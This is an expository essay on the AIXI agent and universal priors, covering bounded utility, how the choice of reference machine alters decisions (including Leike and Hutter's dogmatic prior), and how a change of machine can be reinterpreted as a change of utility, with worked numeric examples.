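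This generalisation still doesn't allow unbounded utility. Each cycle has finitely many possible actions and perceptions. If utility were unbounded, it would therefore be unbounded among the histories that share some first cycle, then among those that also share some second cycle, and so on. Together, these cycles form a single infinite history. However long another history agrees with it, their utilities can differ by an arbitrarily large amount, so utility isn't continuous there. In the example of the good days, the discontinuity is at the history in which every day is good.

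An agent with bounded utility may still have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the cycle in which it presses. Its utility never exceeds 1, but pressing one cycle later always earns more, and never pressing earns nothing. They show that if the utility function is also continuous, this case cannot arise and an optimal policy exists.

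### The missing probability

AIXI's mixture includes environments that stop producing perceptions, and here too we can interpret the missing weight as death or as ignorance. One of Wyeth and Hutter's examples shows that this choice can matter a great deal. In each cycle, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount factor is 2^-t.

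If the missing weight means death and death is worth nothing, always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. With action 2, the agent receives the reward in cycle t with probability 1/2^t, so always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + ...) = 2/3, and action 1 is better.

If the missing weight instead reflects ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation that the set of possible rewards allows, which here is a reward of 1 in every cycle. Action 2 is now better. Always taking it brings at least 1 in every cycle, worth 1 in total, plus an extra 1 in each cycle the agent survives, worth another 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 1/3.

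We can also subtract 2 from every reward, so that the two actions bring −1 and 0.

| | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards 1 and 2, missing weight as death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Rewards 1 and 2, missing weight as ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rewards −1 and 0, missing weight as death | −1 | 0 |
| Rewards −1 and 0, missing weight as ignorance | −1 | −2/3 |

When the missing weight means death, the change reverses the agent's choice, because death is still worth zero while everything else has become worse. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter found in 2016 that agents with only negative rewards can become suicidal for this reason. The pessimistic rule keeps the same ranking, as expected when only the zero of the utility scale moves. The two rules agree if rewards can be zero but never negative, because the worst continuation is then worth the same as death.

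Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing weight matches an agent's real chance of dying. They also admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest there may be a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead. Pessimism also requires utility to have a lower bound. If utility could fall without limit after any history, the worst continuation would be worth minus infinity. Because AIXI's mixture gives some weight to environments that stop after any given history, every policy would be worth minus infinity too.

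## How the choice of reference machine changes decisions, 2010–2022

AIXI's prior depends on which universal machine is used to measure the length of programs. A difference between machines that causes a predictor only a few extra errors can make an agent choose badly forever. People who use such priors for prediction usually treat the choice of machine as harmless. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a similar practice in algorithmic information theory, where researchers usually call the choice largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold on every universal machine.

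### What a predictor loses

Suppose we use the priors of two machines, U and V, to predict a sequence bit by bit. A prediction's loss is 1 bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. If U can imitate V with a 10-bit prefix, the invariance theorem implies that U's total loss exceeds V's by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. If a program can produce the sequence exactly, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity.

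The two priors can still be very different before any data come in. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an example with a string s of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, U_nice, s has a weight of about 2^-1,000,000. A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its input is 0, and if its input starts with 1, it runs the rest of the input on U_nice. U_bad is universal because it can run any program for U_nice, but it gives s a weight of more than 1/2.

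If we use the same trick to predict a sequence, the predictor starts by predicting s. After the first bit that differs from s, it makes the same predictions as it would have with U_nice, so the strange machine causes at most one extra mistake.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that this reassurance depends on whether we fix the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero. But if we fix the sequence first, the complexities that two machines assign to it can differ by any amount. The predictions of any two universal priors also never converge on some sequences, although no program can produce those sequences.

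### Actions an agent never tries

A forecaster who wrongly expects snow will see that it doesn't fall. But someone who wrongly believes that a red berry is deadly won't eat it, so she never finds out that she was mistaken, and she can go on believing it all her life however much she learns about everything else.

AIXI has the same problem. As it acts, its estimate of the reward its own policy will bring converges to the truth, but its estimate for actions it doesn't take isn't guaranteed to. The limit on a predictor's errors still applies to what AIXI observes, but AIXI never observes the results of actions it hasn't tried. So we can't derive a limit on lost reward from the limit on errors.

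### Müller's search for a natural machine

One solution would be to show that some machines are more natural than others. Müller proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. U_bad needs one bit to imitate U_nice, but U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad, because U_nice's input has to include s.

To make this precise, Müller treated a universal machine that has read one bit of its input as a new machine, which takes the rest of the input. After reading a 1, for example, U_bad behaves exactly like U_nice. At least one of the two possible bits always leads to another universal machine, so we can take an endless random walk among universal machines, tossing a coin whenever both bits lead to one. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share would measure how natural the machine is, and we could average the priors of all machines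 using these shares as weights.

Suppose there were only the two machines in the example, and s had 20 bits instead of a million. The walk would leave U_bad at once, but at each step it would have only about a one in a million chance of moving back from U_nice. So it would spend about a millionth of its time at U_bad, as we would hope.

The method fails when all universal machines are included. Müller constructed a series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which Mₙ reads a block of n bits. If the bits are all zeros, Mₙ turns into an ordinary universal machine, so every machine in the series is universal. Otherwise, it turns into the next machine in the series. A walk that starts at M₁ has a chance of 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × ..., or about 29%, of never meeting a block of zeros and moving along the series forever. Because of this possibility, there are no long-run shares to use as weights.

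Müller found that some smaller collections of machines do have long-run shares. However, we can rename the outputs of all the machines in any such collection in the same way, and the renamed collection works just as well. For example, we might describe a box of gas by listing its particles' positions before their velocities, or the other way round. A program can translate between the two descriptions, and we can't tell from the machines which is right.

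Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail. His theorems cover only random walks of this kind, so the broader conclusion rests on the point about renaming. That point is a strong reason to think that the structure of the machines can't single one out, but people could still agree on a machine for other reasons.

### A machine that makes all actions equal

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that a bad choice of reference machine can ruin AIXI's decisions. Their first example is an agent with a finite lifetime, which gives no weight to rewards after cycle m.

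Suppose m is 3 and the agent chooses between actions 0 and 1 in each cycle. Leike and Hutter define a machine that treats the first three bits of any program as a key. Wherever the key has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program. If the agent chooses 101 and the key is 011, the environment receives 110.

All eight keys have the same weight, so whatever the agent chooses, the environment is equally likely to receive any of the eight possible sequences of actions. The agent therefore expects the same reward from every policy, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Working out part of the key wouldn't help, because each bit affects only one action.

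This machine is universal, since a key of zeros leaves the actions alone. But it is very strange, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. An agent that acted once a second for a day would need a key of 86,400 bits. If we kept the machine and gave the agent a longer life, the proof would no longer apply. A predictor could also do badly on such a machine, because the shortest program for any sequence is longer than m bits, so the limit on errors doesn't rule out a mistake in each of the first m predictions.

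### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's second example needs only a small change to the prior, and it works for agents that never die. For any computable policy, however foolish, there is a universal machine that makes AIXI follow it, as long as AIXI expects the policy to bring more than some tiny amount of reward.

The construction mixes the ordinary universal mixture of all environments with a second, feared environment. The feared environment behaves exactly like the universal mixture while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from that policy. A program can simulate the feared environment, and mixing it with a universal mixture gives another universal mixture, so some universal machine has the result as its prior.

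Suppose an agent has two levers, and the chosen policy is always to pull the left one. Value ranges from 0, for no reward ever, to 1, for the highest reward in every cycle. Under the ordinary mixture, the agent expects a value of 0.3 from the left lever and 0.9 from the right. If the feared environment has weight w, the left lever is still worth 0.3, because its value is the same in both environments. The right lever is worth (1 − w) × 0.9.

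| Weight of the feared environment | Left lever | Right lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | right |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 | right |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.27 | left |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.009 | left |

The agent stays with the left lever if w, the weight on the feared environment, is above 2/3. At a weight of 0.6, it pulls the right lever, and a single reward above zero proves that it isn't in the feared environment. At 0.7, it stays with the left lever and never finds out. The odds of the feared environment are 3 to 2 in the first case and 7 to 3 in the second, a difference of less than one bit.

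Waiting doesn't help, because the two environments predict the same observations as long as the agent pulls the left lever. After a million pulls, the weight of the feared environment is still 0.7, even though the agent may by then predict very well what the left lever does.

In the general proof, the feared environment has weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture has weight ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.01, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of the feared environment. Even if leaving the policy would earn the maximum value of 1 under the ordinary mixture, the agent would expect a value of at most 1/101 from leaving. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from following it.

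Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with this dogmatic prior would also get only a third of the bits right, although guessing at random would get half. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the dogmatic prior as its main example of how AIXI can fail to learn to act well.

The result depends on the possibility of permanent losses. Leike and Hutter note an exception for simpler environments in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. In these environments, an agent that looks further and further ahead as time passes learns to act optimally. A bad experiment sets the agent back by only a limited amount of time, and the benefits of what it learns can eventually outweigh that loss.

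### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Scores range from 0 to 1, and AIXI gets the highest possible score if its prior and the test use the same reference machine.

With a different reference machine, AIXI can get almost the lowest possible score. Suppose its first action is to pull the left lever. We design a test that gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment where starting with the left lever means never getting any reward, and starting with the right lever means always getting the maximum. The ordinary mixture gets the remaining 0.01. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with the right lever scores at least 0.99. We can also keep the original test and give AIXI a dogmatic prior, which brings its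 score as close to the minimum as we like.

Any computable policy can score close to the maximum for intelligence under some choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents the Legg–Hutter score as a formal measure of machine intelligence and says the choice of the universal prior isn't arbitrary, because it has a mathematical basis in first principles. It also says no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior. That is true, but it doesn't help us choose between priors, and an argument for preferring short programs doesn't determine which machine we should use to measure their length.

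Pareto optimality is another standard that doesn't depend on weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal with any universal prior, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too.

If policies A and B differ, there is some history after which they choose different actions. An environment can produce this history and then give the maximum reward forever to an agent that takes A's action, and nothing to any other. B does worse than A there, so B can't Pareto dominate A. The environment is computable even if A isn't, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including one that always takes the same action.

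Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because the best behaviour depends on the reference machine. AIXI still maximises expected reward under its own prior, as any expected-utility maximiser does, but this does not make it the best agent under every prior.

### Convergence or computability

Defenders of the universal prior can still say that the machine doesn't matter for pure prediction in the long run. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so they agree about which events have probability zero. By a standard theorem about learning, each of them is then certain that their predictions will converge as they see more of the same data. (The sequences on which they never converge have a total probability of zero.)

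Another objection is that no program can compute a universal prior. The usual reply is that programs can approximate one, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. But computable approximations need not converge with each other, so this reply undermines the reply about convergence.

The reason is an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 and Sterkenburg restates. Let p be any computable probability distribution over sequences of bits. Given a program for p, we can write a short program that repeatedly computes p's probabilities for the next bit and prints the less likely bit, or a 0 if both are equally likely. Call the resulting sequence D. Since p never gives the next bit of D a probability above 1/2, it gives the first 20 bits a probability of at most about one in a million, and the whole sequence a probability of zero.

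A second approximation, q, based on another machine or another time limit, also has a sequence that it can't learn, but this sequence may differ from the first. If q gives D a positive probability and the data follow D, q comes to predict each next bit with near certainty. Since p never does better than a coin toss on the same data, their predictions never converge.

The universal priors converge, but nobody can compute them. If we use computable approximations instead, the choice of machine may matter forever, and so may the choice of approximation method.

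Each approximation must rule out some computable sequence. If we accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are impossible, we therefore rule out at least one computable sequence before we see any data. The universal prior was meant to avoid assumptions of this kind.

If a computable process produces all of a physical agent's choices, it is hard to see what would make the uncomputable prior its real one, even if someone replies that the approximations only report what the agent believes. Sterkenburg adds that anyone who uses an approximation has to decide when to stop improving it. If a program makes this decision, the resulting predictor is computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

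This is less of a problem for someone who agrees with Savage that a prior expresses personal opinions. On that view, people with different priors may reasonably go on disagreeing. The dilemma affects those who wanted a prior that anyone could accept without making assumptions about the world.

It also applies only to prediction. An agent that has to choose actions doesn't have even the first option, because a dogmatic prior can mislead it forever, even if the agent uses that prior exactly.

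### Agreeing on a simple machine

The most obvious reply to these results is to choose a simple machine and avoid strange ones. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine without being arbitrary, but he expected complexity estimates from reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is small compared with the complexity of *War and Peace*.

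Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, review the machines proposed since then. Levin suggested one that he hoped would differ from other natural choices by at most a few hundred bits, and perhaps by only several tens. Gregory Chaitin based one on the programming language LISP, and John Tromp designed one with a core of only 425 bits. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody else made any essential use of Levin's or Chaitin's. They compare the difference between two machines to the size of an interpreter that runs one programming language in another. From the interpreters of early home computers, they roughly estimate this difference at 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

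Such differences are more than large enough to change a decision. As Levin noted, complexity often appears as an exponent, so even a few dozen bits can change a result enormously. In the lever example, a difference of less than one bit was enough to change the decision.

Leike and Hutter consider a stricter rule, under which an acceptable machine and some reference machine must each be able to imitate the other with a short prefix. This would exclude the machine with the 86,400-bit key, but it would be much less effective against dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the prefix has to describe the feared policy, ε and the ordinary machine. A policy such as "always pull the left lever" has a very short description, so the rule would mainly exclude complicated dogmas.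 We would still have to choose the reference machine.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one minimal machine by convention. Each person's knowledge and favourite programming language would then go into an oracle, a store of information that the machine can consult. This makes people's different starting points explicit, and the paper's error bounds take the oracle into account. But the paper notes that we can build an oracle with finite information into a new machine and get the same predictions. People who agree on the machine can therefore still disagree as much as before, because they can choose different oracles.

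### Starting with data

We could give the agent a lot of data before it makes any choices and let the data correct its prior, instead of looking for the right machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes a predictor that does this with all universal machines at once. It starts with a weight for each machine and updates the weights as it sees a set of example sequences. If one machine's prior gave the examples eight times the probability that another's did, its weight relative to the other's rises by a factor of eight.

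Young proves that the predictor's average error, relative to the process that generated the examples, shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. He also proves that predictors of this kind are exactly the ones we can get from single universal machines. Averaging over all machines therefore gives the prior of one more machine, and this prior isn't neutral because the machine depends on the weights we started with.

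For an agent that acts, the content of the data also matters. A record of the left lever alone, however long, can't change the weight of the feared environment. A record of someone pulling the right lever and getting a reward would refute that environment, if the agent is sure that the same rules apply to itself. But the agent might instead fear an environment that punishes only its own departures from the policy, which another agent's experience can't refute.

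### Forcing the agent to explore

The third approach changes how the agent chooses. Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts future rewards has little time to learn, so it relies heavily on its prior from the start and never collects the evidence that would correct it.

In 2013 Tor Lattimore described an agent called BayesExp, which sometimes explores even when exploring looks worse under its prior. Averaged over time, the gap between its expected reward and the best it could achieve shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever reference machine we use. AIXI doesn't meet this standard. No agent can meet the stronger standard, which requires the gap itself, not just its average, to shrink to zero in all these environments.

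However, BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous. If the feared environment has a weight of 0.99, pulling the right lever lowers the agent's expected value from 0.3 to 0.009. Pulling it is a good idea only if the fear is groundless, and the agent can't find that out without trying.

The standard that BayesExp meets is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its present position, not with what it could have done at the start. An agent stuck somewhere with no rewards meets the standard, since nothing it could do there would be better.

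## How a reference machine can encode an agent's preferences

Attempts to find the right reference machine, or to correct for a bad one, assume that the machine is part of what an agent believes. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015), by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, describes an agent that cares about every possible universe and weights each by the universal prior. In the discussion that followed, Kosoy suggested picturing these universes as the outputs of a universal machine running on random bits. A reader asked how we could know which machine it is. Kosoy replied that perhaps only the product of the utility function and the prior is meaningful, in which case we could interpret a change of machine as a change of utility function. She credited this view to a contributor who wrote as Coscott.

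Kosoy made the remark in passing, without proof. An agent's choices stay the same if we multiply the probability of each state by some factor and divide the utilities there by the same factor. But a universal prior has to come from a universal machine, and it isn't obvious that the prior still does after we multiply its weights by how much the agent cares about each world. It does if this amount of concern is computable and stays within fixed limits.

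### Moving concern into the prior

Let m(x) be the weight of world x, and let u(x,a) be the utility of act a in that world. Suppose u is bounded, so every act has an expected utility. Let g be a computable function that gives each world a concern factor, a positive number for how much that world counts. Suppose g(x) is never below some number c above zero and never above some number C. Define

m'(x) = g(x)m(x)/2C and u'(x,a) = u(x,a)/g(x).

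Multiplying m'(x) by u'(x,a) cancels g(x) and leaves m(x)u(x,a)/2C. Every act's expected utility is therefore divided by 2C, so the acts keep their ranking. The new utility function is also bounded, because dividing by g(x) multiplies a utility by at most 1/c.

*Properties of Optimal Prefix-Free Machines as Instantaneous Codes* (Tadaki, 2010) defines a universal probability as a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all others. The new weights meet this definition. They sum to at most 1/2, because g(x)/2C is at most 1/2 and the weights m(x) sum to at most 1. A program can approximate m'(x) from below by approximating m(x) from below, computing g(x) as precisely as needed and multiplying the two. The new weights also dominate every semimeasure that m dominates, because m'(x) is at least c/2C times m(x). For example, if c/2C is 1/16 and m gives every world at least 1/1,000 of its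 weight under a semimeasure P, then m' gives every world at least 1/16,000 of its weight under P.

### An example with three worlds

Suppose an agent is choosing between Plan A and Plan B and doesn't know which world she is in. On the old machine, each of the three worlds in the table has only one program that prints it. The program is 4 bits long for World 1, 2 bits for World 2 and 3 bits for World 3. Both plans are worth zero in all other worlds.

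| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the old machine | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Weight on the new machine | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 |
| Utility of Plan A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility of Plan B | 0 | 3 | 4 |

With the old weights, Plan A is worth 2/16 + 2/4 = 0.625 and Plan B is worth 3/4 + 4/8 = 1.25, so she chooses Plan B.

Now suppose she cares eight times as much about whatever happens in World 1. We can describe this by multiplying her utilities in World 1 by eight. Plan A then has a utility of 16 in World 1, which raises its expected utility to 16/16 + 2/4 = 1.5, so she chooses Plan A.

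We can also keep the utilities in the table and change the weights. The concern factor is 8 for World 1 and 1 for every other world, so 2C is 16, and the new weights are in the second row. Plan A is now worth 2/32 + 2/64 = 6/64 and Plan B is worth 3/64 + 4/128 = 5/64. Both values are a sixteenth of those we got by changing the utilities, and she again chooses Plan A.

The new weights correspond to programs of 5, 6 and 7 bits. World 1's program is now one bit longer, and the other two are four bits longer. So caring eight times as much about World 1 has the same effect as making its programs three bits shorter relative to all others, since 2³ = 8. World 1 was the least probable of the three on the old machine and is the most probable on the new one.

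### Building the machine

We still need a universal machine with exactly these weights. The main tool is the Kraft–Chaitin theorem. Suppose a program lists requests, each consisting of a length n and a string to print. If the weights 2^-n sum to at most 1, there is a prefix-free machine that has, for each request, a program of length n that prints the string. *Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random* (Calude and Hay, 2008) gives an explicit algorithm and a computer-checked proof of the theorem.

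The algorithm keeps a list of free strings, which at first contains only the empty string. For a request of length n, it takes the longest free string of at most n bits and appends zeros until it has n bits. Each time it appends a zero, it also frees the string with a 1 in place of that zero. A first request for 4 bits uses 0000 and leaves 1, 01, 001 and 0001 free. A request for 6 bits then uses 000100 and frees 00011 and 000101.

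The algorithm never gets stuck, because the free strings always have different lengths. If they all had more than n bits, their total weight would be less than 1/2^(n+1) + 1/2^(n+2) + ... = 1/2^n. So if their total weight is at least 1/2^n, the weight of an n-bit program, at least one free string has n bits or fewer.

To build the new machine, we first choose a whole number k such that 2^-k is at most c/2C, and reserve a prefix of k bits. When an input begins with this prefix, the new machine runs the rest of the input on the old machine. This gives every world a weight of 2^-k × m(x), which is never more than m'(x). The weight that is still missing is

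r(x) = m(x) × (g(x)/2C − 2^-k).

The total of r is at most 1/2, and so is the weight of the reserved prefix, so there is room for both.

We approximate r(x) from below for all worlds in turn. Whenever the estimate for a world exceeds the weight we have assigned it so far, we request the shortest program whose weight fits in the gap. As Calude and Hay point out, each request closes at least half the gap, so the assigned weight approaches r(x).

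In the example, c/2C is 1/16, so the prefix needs 4 bits. It gives Worlds 1, 2 and 3 weights of 1/256, 1/64 and 1/128. Worlds 2 and 3 need no more weight, but World 1 still needs 1/32 − 1/256 = 7/256. Programs of 6, 7 and 8 bits can supply this, since 4/256 + 2/256 + 1/256 = 7/256. If the prefix is 0000, the algorithm assigns World 1 the additional programs 000100, 0001010 and 00010110.

The shortest program for World 1 now has 6 bits, but all its programs together have the same weight as one 5-bit program. In general, the length of the shortest program doesn't determine a world's exact weight. Tadaki proves that we can change any such machine so that every string has infinitely many programs, without changing the length of any shortest program.

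The new machine is universal because the reserved prefix lets it run every old program with 4 extra bits. The right weights alone wouldn't guarantee universality. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, proves that every lower semicomputable semimeasure over finite strings is the prior of some prefix-free machine, which needn't be universal. He also shows that even a universal machine's prior over sequences is the prior of some non-universal machine.

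The construction also depends on g being computable. If we subtract one lower semicomputable function from another, we usually can't approximate the result from below, because our estimate of the number we are subtracting may keep rising. Here we can, because r(x) is m(x) times a number we can calculate as precisely as we like.

### Priors over data sequences

The same exchange works for the prior M over data sequences. Suppose an agent cares eight times as much about sequences that begin with 1 as about those that begin with 0. We give each string that begins with 1 half its old weight, and each string that begins with 0 a sixteenth. We can also write this new prior as

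(1/16) × M + (7/16) × M₁,

where M₁ agrees with M on strings that begin with 1 and is zero on strings that begin with 0.

*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves that, apart from a technicality about the empty string, the priors of universal machines are exactly the universal mixtures. A universal mixture is a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, where every weight is positive, the weights sum to at most 1, and a program can approximate the weights from below. M is such a mixture and M₁ is one of the semimeasures in it, so mixing some M₁ into M gives another universal mixture. Some universal machine therefore has exactly this new prior.

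Earlier work showed only that priors of these two kinds are equal up to a constant factor. That is enough for most purposes in prediction but not here, because the agent's extra concern for sequences that begin with 1 is a constant factor.

Dominance alone doesn't guarantee that a prior comes from a universal machine either. Wood and colleagues take a prior that dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure and change it so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. The new prior is still dominant, but no universal machine has it as its prior. An agent with this prior would be certain that at least one bit will appear. A universal machine's prior can't give that certainty, because for every n, including zero, some programs run another program until it has printed n bits and then stop. After any string of n bits, the probability that no further bit appears is therefore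 at least a positive constant times 2^-K(n).

Wood and colleagues turn a mixture into a machine by splitting each weight into powers of 1/2 and using the Kraft–Chaitin theorem to assign code strings. When the input begins with one of these strings, the machine runs the corresponding machine from a list. Sterkenburg found a gap in this proof. A list of machines can cover every semimeasure without including every machine, so the combined machine might not be universal. He closes the gap by ensuring that the list includes at least one universal machine, which makes the combined machine universal, as the reserved prefix does.

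Sterkenburg's main theorem makes it hard to argue that the old prior is still the real one because it comes from tosses of a fair coin. If the coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, each universal machine's prior changes, but the set of priors from all universal machines stays the same. This is also true of any other computable source of random bits, as long as it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability and we use only machines whose code strings the source can produce. He concludes that we can't justify the universal prior by saying that it treats all inputs of the same length alike.

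Hutter argued that the best mixture gives each semimeasure a weight of 2^-K, because these weights dominate every other lower semicomputable choice of weights. But Sterkenburg proves that we can write every universal mixture with weights that have this property, so the property doesn't favour one mixture over another. Calling m the agent's beliefs and m' a distortion of them would need a different justification.

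### Why concern must have limits

Suppose an agent cares about each world x in proportion to the number of happy lives in it. This concern factor, g(x), is computable but unbounded. The dominance proof that ruled out unbounded computable utilities therefore applies to g too, so the sum of g(x)m(x) over all worlds is infinite, and dividing by a constant can't turn these weights into a semimeasure. The agent can't avoid the problems of unbounded utility by moving its concern for lives into the prior, because the sum of the prior's weights then diverges instead of the expected utility.

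Without a lower limit on the concern factors, the new weights are still a semimeasure but lose dominance. If we number the worlds and give world n a concern factor of 2^-n, the weight of world 1,000 falls by a factor of 2^1,000. An agent with this prior would need 1,000 more bits of evidence to become convinced that it is in world 1,000, however short the program for that world is. The extra evidence needed would grow without limit for later worlds. The utilities would also become unbounded, since a utility of 1 in world n would become 2^n.

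Both limits are necessary as well as sufficient. A universal prior must dominate m, because m is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure. If g(x)m(x) is at least some positive constant times m(x) for every world x, then g(x) is at least that constant. So a computable concern factor gives a universal prior (after dividing by a large enough number) exactly when the factor stays between two positive limits.

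This also restricts how much of the prior we can explain as concern. A concern factor can change the odds between two worlds by at most C/c, which was 8 in the example. On an ordinary machine, a world of a million zeros has more than 2^900,000 times the weight of a typical world of a million coin tosses. So no fixed limit on concern would let an agent treat simple and complicated worlds alike at every length. Kosoy said that if we allow all bounded utility functions, the prior only determines how the product behaves in the limit. Changing the machine changes which worlds the agent favours, but the general preference for simple worlds remains.

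### Giving better worlds shorter programs

In Jeffrey's theory, the permitted factor is a linear function of desirability. If the desirability V of a whole world is bounded and computable, a change of machine can produce this factor too. (Bolker's axioms exclude single worlds with positive probability, but the formulas for the two measures still work.)

Suppose V lies between 0 and 1. The factor from Eve's second representation, V + 1/2, then lies between 1/2 and 3/2, so c/2C is 1/6 and a 3-bit prefix works for the construction. The new machine gives a world of desirability 1 three times as much extra weight as a world of desirability 0. The new desirability is 1.5V/(V + 1/2), which ranks all propositions as before. Good worlds have shorter programs on this machine, so the agent seems more optimistic, but she cares less about the difference between good worlds and the best ones.

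We can't use an arbitrary concern factor here, because Jeffrey's agent compares averages over different sets of worlds. Only a factor that is a linear function of V always keeps these averages in the same order. We could use an arbitrary factor with Plans A and B because each plan has an outcome in every world, so we compare both plans over the same worlds.

Jeffrey's theory also allows the factor to get arbitrarily close to zero, as 1 − V did when it turned a bounded desirability function into an unbounded one. When it does, the new weights don't dominate the old ones, and no universal machine has them as its prior. In Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences can sometimes be described either by a bounded desirability function or by one that is unbounded on one side. If we require a universal prior and a computable desirability function, every permitted description is bounded.

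### What a change of machine leaves alone

Like any such rescaling, a concern factor can't change the order or relative spacing of outcomes within a world. In the example, Plan A is better in World 1, and Plan B is better in Worlds 2 and 3, whatever factor we choose.

Changing the machine therefore affects only how the agent trades off gains in one world against losses in another. If one plan is better in every world, the agent chooses it on every machine. An agent who knew which world she was in would make the same choices whichever machine she started with.

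AIXI is different because its rewards are part of what its prior predicts. We can treat each environment as a world and choose a new reference machine that multiplies each environment's weight by a concern factor. To keep AIXI's choices the same, we would have to divide its utility in each environment by that environment's factor. But we can't, because AIXI's utility is the discounted sum of its rewards, and a reward of 1 counts the same in every environment.

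We can't compensate for a change of reference machine by dividing the rewards, because an environment that gives a reward of 1/8 wherever another gives 1 is a different environment, with its own weight in AIXI's prior. AIXI could tell the two apart as soon as it received a reward. So if we change the machine and keep AIXI's formula, we may change AIXI's choices, and we can't adjust its utility to prevent this.

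In the example of the agent with two levers, suppose the ordinary prior gives the feared environment a weight of one in a million, and a dogmatic prior gives it 0.7. The dogmatic prior raises the odds by a factor of about 2.3 million, so such an adjustment would require an agent with the ordinary prior to care 2.3 million times as much about rewards in the feared environment. That agent would also pull the left lever forever, but we could describe it as devoted to one very improbable environment rather than afraid of it. It wouldn't be AIXI, though, because AIXI can't value the same reward differently in different environments.

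### Learning from evidence

Suppose two agents have the same preferences, but one has prior m and utility u, and the other has prior m' and utility u'. New evidence doesn't make their choices differ, just as with the two descriptions of Mr. Smith. Bayes' rule multiplies m(x) and m'(x) by the same number, the probability of the evidence in world x, so their ratio is still g(x)/2C. Each agent then divides by its own total, which doesn't affect how it ranks acts.

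If they learn that they are in either World 1 or World 3, the probability of World 1 becomes (1/16)/(1/16 + 1/8) = 1/3 under the old weights and (1/32)/(1/32 + 1/128) = 4/5 under the new ones.

| | Probability of World 1 | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prior, with utilities in World 1 multiplied by 8 | 1/3 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| New prior, with the original utilities | 4/5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The agents disagree about which world is more likely, but both value Plan A exactly twice as much as Plan B. Their odds between Worlds 1 and 3 differ by a factor of 8 both before and after the evidence.

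A factor like this matters less and less to someone who only wants to predict, because it adds only a limited amount to the total error. In *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, Hutter (2003) restates a bound Solomonoff proved in 1978 on the expected total of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. If a new machine makes the shortest program for the true distribution 20 bits longer, this bound rises by about 7.

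### Gliders in every universe

Kosoy relied on this feature of prediction when she tried to define a utility function for all possible universes. Her example is an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent wants as many gliders as possible, where a glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. An agent that assumed it was in the Game of Life would not value gliders anywhere else, such as on a computer in our universe. Kosoy wanted an agent that would look for the Game of Life in any universe and create gliders there.

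She represents each universe as an infinite sequence of bits. An encoding matches every possible history of the grid, including those that break the rules, with exactly one sequence. The utility function counts the gliders in cells that obey the rules and subtracts a penalty for cells that don't. It multiplies the contribution from time t by β^t, where β is below 1, to keep the total bounded.

The encoding matters because the prior gives more weight to simpler sequences, but Kosoy argued that its effect is slight. Switching encodings changes the weights by a factor of at most about 2^K, where K is the complexity of the translation between the two encodings. Switching reference machines has a similar effect, and she said such differences become negligible for agents with a lot of evidence.

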